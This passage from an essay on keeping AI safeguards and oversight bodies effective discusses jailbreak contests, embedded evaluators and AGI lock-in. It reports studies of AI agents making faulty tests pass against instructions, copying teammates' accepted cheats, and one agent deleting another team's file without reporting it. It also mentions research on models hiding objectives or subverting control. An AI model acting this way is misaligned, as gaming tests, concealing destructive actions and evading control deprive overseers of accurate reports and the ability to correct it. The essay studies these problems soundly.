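Like the Key Bridge's protection, a model's training can become inadequate without changing, most clearly when people invent new attacks. In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) invited the public to try to make 22 models misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. In another public contest in November 2026, participants succeeded 157,308 times in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

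The small fall in the success rate is weak evidence that models have become harder to attack, because the models, participants and forbidden behaviors all differed between the contests. The contests do show that people keep finding attacks that work. A model does not change in response to these attacks until its developer retrains it. The developer can also add an outside filter or withdraw the model, but nobody can withdraw copies of an openly published model that people have already downloaded.

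Nobody in these contests measured decay directly, which would require trying each year's new attacks on the same unchanged model. I would expect the attacks' success rate to rise, but how fast is unknown.

People can also start using a model in ways its training didn't prepare it for. OpenAI published its August 2025 statement after people had begun turning to ChatGPT for life advice and support as well as for writing and code. New tools raise the stakes further, because an agent can carry out a bad decision that a chatbot could only recommend. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "mis-evolution"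 for what can go wrong as agents expand their own memory and tools.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so one agent's bad behavior can become part of another's input. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

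Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for about 80% of the agents.

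| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The teammate's example explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated without an example to copy. A fairer comparison changes only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Increasing that number from zero to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84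 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the team experiments provide, because after the first round the agents' own choices helped determine who had a cheating neighbor. But on the first problem, cheating rose every round, from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

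As in Vaughan's account of NASA, the rule stayed in force throughout, but past acceptance became the reason for breaking it. One agent reasoned that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable", much as shuttle managers had described O-ring damage as within previously accepted experience. The timing of an honest agent's warning also mattered. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it already had.

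The two cases differ in how the behavior develops and how long it lasts. NASA's standards slipped over several years, among people who believed they were following the rules, whereas the agents broke an explicit rule after seeing one example. The agents may also have copied the cheat partly because it showed them how to pass the test, which would explain why many copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it.

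Most of the agents' habit also disappeared when the conversation ended. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A company can start new agents with an empty record, while NASA could not clear its engineers' memories between flights. The company loses that advantage if accepted cheats stay in a shared code library or enter the next model's training data. Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting harm.

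### New models start again

A developer trains safety behavior again for each major new model, so damage to one fine-tuned copy or one long conversation doesn't automatically pass to the next generation. If models wore out as a matter of course, their age should explain much of how they behave. Gray Swan's results from December 2026 suggest that other things matter far more. Its cheating test puts agents through 25 scenarios and has covered 20 models, including these:

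| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are current models, too new for age to explain such a large gap. Differences in training, size and purpose are much more likely explanations.

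The table is less useful for judging whether models are getting safer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, which is the opposite of decay, but 25 scenarios leave a lot of uncertainty. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Comparing results from different tests is riskier still. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of UK AISI's cybersecurity test runs, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. UK AISI treats these rates as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% to GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% may not reflect an improvement, because UK AISI's agents were trying to hack, while Gray Swan's were doing ordinary tasks.

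A model's rank also depends on which safeguard is measured. Google's newest Gemini models cheat more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A developer could therefore release a model that resists attacks better than the last one but is worse at following the rules of its task.

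## How could an AI oversight institution stay effective for decades?

A developer can retrain a model whose safeguards have weakened, but somebody has to notice first. If that job falls to an oversight institution, meaning a body that checks the conduct of others, the institution has to keep its own abilities in order. It can lose at least six things:

| What it can lose | How that could happen | A sign that outsiders could look for |
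|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Staff leave for better-paid jobs at the companies | It finds fewer planted faults |
| Access | Companies narrow what it may see | They refuse more of its requests |
| Independence | It comes to rely on a company for money or future work | It stops contradicting the company |
| Budget | Funding stays flat while the number of models grows | It spends fewer hours on each model |
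| Legal mandate | A government repeals or narrows its powers | The law changes |
| Relevance | It keeps testing for old hazards | Incidents happen that none of its tests covered |

Barkett and colleagues think AI overseers are already falling behind in expertise because people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them. On this view, the knowledge collects inside the companies and the gap widens every year. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the gap, and outsiders who work inside a company can learn some of what its staff know.

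### Decay or decision?

Some of these losses build up slowly, while others follow from a single decision. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 and changed it in 2025.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government also dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work and added a team on criminal misuse. In 2026 the institute was still testing the newest models for cheating and unauthorized actions, so it had kept much of its original job.

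The American institute changed more. It grew out of an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept its voluntary testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also had to assess foreign AI systems and help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. It published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models that September, and in early 2026 it began work on standards for AI agents.

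Ministers and officials made both changes openly and all at once, so neither was drift. Whether either was decay depends on the hazard. Britain's institute now offers less protection against biased models and perhaps more against criminals. To find out, someone would have to compare how well each body tested for the same hazard before and after its change.

Renewal only helps against slow decay. Even an inspectorate with excellent training can suddenly lose its mandate, and the best protection against that is to make the mandate harder to revoke. Congress wrote the arrangements for Naval Reactors into law, but it had never passed a law establishing the American institute. However, making a body hard to abolish also makes it hard to fix if its founders designed it badly.

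### How often, and how thoroughly?

Suppose 12 lapses arise at a company each year, and an annual inspection clears half of the backlog. If the company starts with none, the first inspection finds 12 lapses and leaves 6, the second finds 18 and leaves 9, and the third finds 21 and leaves 10.5. The backlog stops growing when each inspection clears as many lapses as arose since the last one. If n lapses arise between inspections and each inspection clears a share c of the backlog, the backlog just before an inspection settles at n/c. In this example, that is 12/0.5 = 24, which the inspection cuts to 12.

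| Inspection | Backlog before | Backlog after | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year, clears half | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Once a year, clears 90% | 13.3 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Four times a year, clears half each time | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Four times a year, clears 16% each time | 18.9 | 15.9 | 17.4 |

Quarterly inspections cut the backlog to a quarter if each is as thorough as an annual one, but that takes about four times the work. If the overseer instead spreads the effort of one annual inspection over four visits, the average falls only from 18 to 17.4 (last row). An agency that doubles its visits without hiring anyone may therefore achieve very little.

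The example also assumes that inspectors can find every kind of lapse. If they can't recognize two of the twelve that occur each year, 20 uncorrected lapses will build up over ten years, no matter how often the inspectors visit. Finding those lapses takes a different inspector or a different test.

### Six ways to renew an overseer

Rotation brings in someone who may see what the last inspector overlooked. The studies of medical devices and restaurants are good evidence that it works, at least for routine inspections. But newcomers lack their predecessors' knowledge and have to learn the business. In a 2003 survey by Congress's investigative agency, most large accounting firms expected a new auditor's first audit to cost over 20% more if companies had to change auditors periodically. The firms had a reason to exaggerate, since they stood to lose clients. Rotation is probably more expensive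 in AI, where few people are qualified to do the work.

When re-certification is required on a fixed schedule, as SUBSAFE does for submarines, permission lapses unless somebody renews it. The same rule can apply to overseers. American medical laboratories have to analyze samples whose contents an outside tester knows, typically five samples three times a year, and a laboratory that keeps failing can lose the right to run that test. Laboratories may take special care with samples they know are tests, so the results can overstate their usual accuracy.

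An AI oversight institution could take a similar exam. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to give a success rate, but an institution that took a new version of this exam every year would know whether its skills were keeping up. Somebody would have to pay to build the models, and each one would be useful only until its hidden goal became known.

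The best evidence for auditing the auditor comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013). Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The changes were introduced together, so the rechecks may have contributed less than the change in who paid. An agency can afford both, because it needs to recheck only a random sample.

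Incident reporting helps an overseer learn about hazards it wasn't looking for. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but only United's pilots had heard about it. The FAA set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. In exchange for the information, the FAA usually waives the penalty when pilots promptly report an unintentional violation. A regulator also has to act on the information it receives, which the FAA failed to do with the close calls near Washington.

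Protected dissent matters inside the overseer as well as inside the company. Barkett and colleagues point out that congressional investigators found FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about certifying the 737 MAX. They want safety objections to get a written reply and to go to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. Some evidence from business suggests that employees often notice wrongdoing and suffer for reporting it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, forced out or given different duties. A right to a written reply takes up managers' time, including time spent on objections that turn out to be wrong.

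Expiry dates force a review even when nobody is worried. Texas reviews most of its agencies about every twelve years and abolishes them unless the legislature votes to keep them. Expiry dates also risk ending a useful body because legislators neglect to renew it. In July 2023 Congress let the legal authority for a chemical plant security program expire, and federal inspectors lost the power to inspect about 3,200 high-risk sites.

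Expiry dates help oversight when they apply to a company's permission to run a model, because the company then has every reason to get the review done. If the overseer's own authority can lapse, the companies it oversees can escape oversight by waiting. The overseer's mandate could still be reviewed regularly, as long as the old mandate stays in force until somebody replaces it.

### Assessors inside AI companies

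In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon also promised employee-like access. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors.

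The published terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six-week pilot |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff use | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
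| What the assessor can disclose | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms for METR from Anthropic's statements and adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, lists its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get more access. Transluce takes no payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings unredacted.

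Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors under control. METR, another assessor at OpenAI, will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. The third assessor, Goodfire, studies models' internal workings and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and the description of that role supports him.

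Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

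Those limits could matter a lot. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI leaders who dealt with an outage didn't understand what another team had already seen. An assessor who could read both groups' messages might have made the connection, while one who could speak only to approved staff might have learned no more than the leaders did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development.

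The companies also have real reasons for caution. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports Reuters' finding that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Every outsider with access is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, including through a connection it had exposed by accident. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

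Delaying assessors' findings is easier to justify than redacting them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay protects the public if it has a firm end and the problem is a security hole that criminals could use.

### What METR's first report shows

METR's first big assessment tests how these rules work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Most of it therefore came before the October announcement. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and took no payment.

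METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up rival developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but still have to trust METR's judgment.

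METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An overseer that had lost its independence would probably not have published that second judgment.

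Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to AI companies socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its public disagreement is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but Gyges is right that it lacks independent authority. Bank examiners get their authority from law, so a bank can't tell them to leave.

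Bank examiners have a mixed record. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle and colleagues compared banks that got extra attention for being among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks elsewhere. The closely watched banks held safer loans and grew just as fast. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim of Columbia University to review its supervision, and staff told him that examiners had become too deferential to the banks, which suggests that legal power doesn't keep examiners from growing too close to the banks they supervise.

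Both companies therefore have reason to consider rotating their evaluators. Neither the terms that Transluce lists nor those reported for METR's team at Anthropic include rotation. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but such rules usually cover people who change employers, not people who stay too long. The lack of rotation matters little in a six-week pilot, but it is more of a concern at Anthropic, where METR has already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. Both companies now use more than one evaluator, so the evaluators could swap tasks every year or two without losing all the knowledge they have gained.

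Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs a clear claim to check and an agreed way to check it, and that research on losing control of AI has produced neither. If Cotra is right, nobody can yet say how good an embedded assessor is, let alone whether it is getting worse.

An assessor's access to a company can already be measured. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. If every assessor did this each year, outsiders could see whether access was shrinking. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. The yearly record should therefore also include what the company did about each finding.

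### Could AI keep an institution's goals stable?

So far, people have staffed every oversight institution, and people retire, forget things and befriend those they oversee. An alternative is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, and possibly trillions, of years.

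Human institutions change course partly because their leaders die and their successors want something else, and partly because a written charter can't settle every new case. AI staff need not age, and an institution could replace any that malfunctioned with copies of the original. It could also store a complete digital mind that understood the founders' goals, so that later staff could restart it and ask what the founders would have wanted in cases the charter didn't settle.

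Digital information also allows error correction. Suppose that a stored copy of the institution's goals has a 0.1% chance of corruption each year. A single copy would last about 1,000 years on average. Now suppose the institution keeps three copies, compares them every year and restores any that disagrees with the other two. It loses the original only if at least two fail in the same year, which has a probability of about

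3 × 0.001² = 0.000003,

or once in about 330,000 years. With five copies, at least three have to fail together, which happens about once in 100 million years. A few extra copies buy an enormous amount of time, as a wider margin did in the model of drift.

The arithmetic works only if the copies fail independently, so copying protects an institution's memory better than its judgment. A flood can destroy one data center and spare the others, but a false argument that persuades one copy of an AI inspector will probably persuade them all. Identical inspectors would also share every blind spot, like the inspectors who never recognize two of the twelve lapses.

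The argument also assumes that developers can give an AI the intended goals, which they cannot yet do reliably, and that the institution is powerful enough to defeat anyone who wants to change it. The most durable institution in the paper has the support of most of the world's economic and military power, which is far more than any sensible government would give an AI inspectorate.

Even if it were feasible, such stability could preserve a mistake as well as a good rule. An overseer founded in 2023 might have locked in the belief that the main danger comes when a company releases a model to the public, but the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. This risk is a good reason not to build what Finnveden and his co-authors describe. It doesn't refute their paper, because they ask whether lock-in is possible, not whether it is wise.

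An AI oversight institution could lock in its goal and leave its methods open. It would always aim to prevent catastrophic harm, while its tests changed with the technology. I think this is the right division, but the institution could still drift. Someone has to decide whether each new test serves the original goal, and a series of reasonable-looking decisions can go wrong, as it did at NASA.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, shows why oversight methods have to change. Its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had also been running a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency had followed its rules, which directed inspectors to the material a country declared. In 1997, its board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors much wider access, but the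 agreement applies only in countries that choose to accept it.
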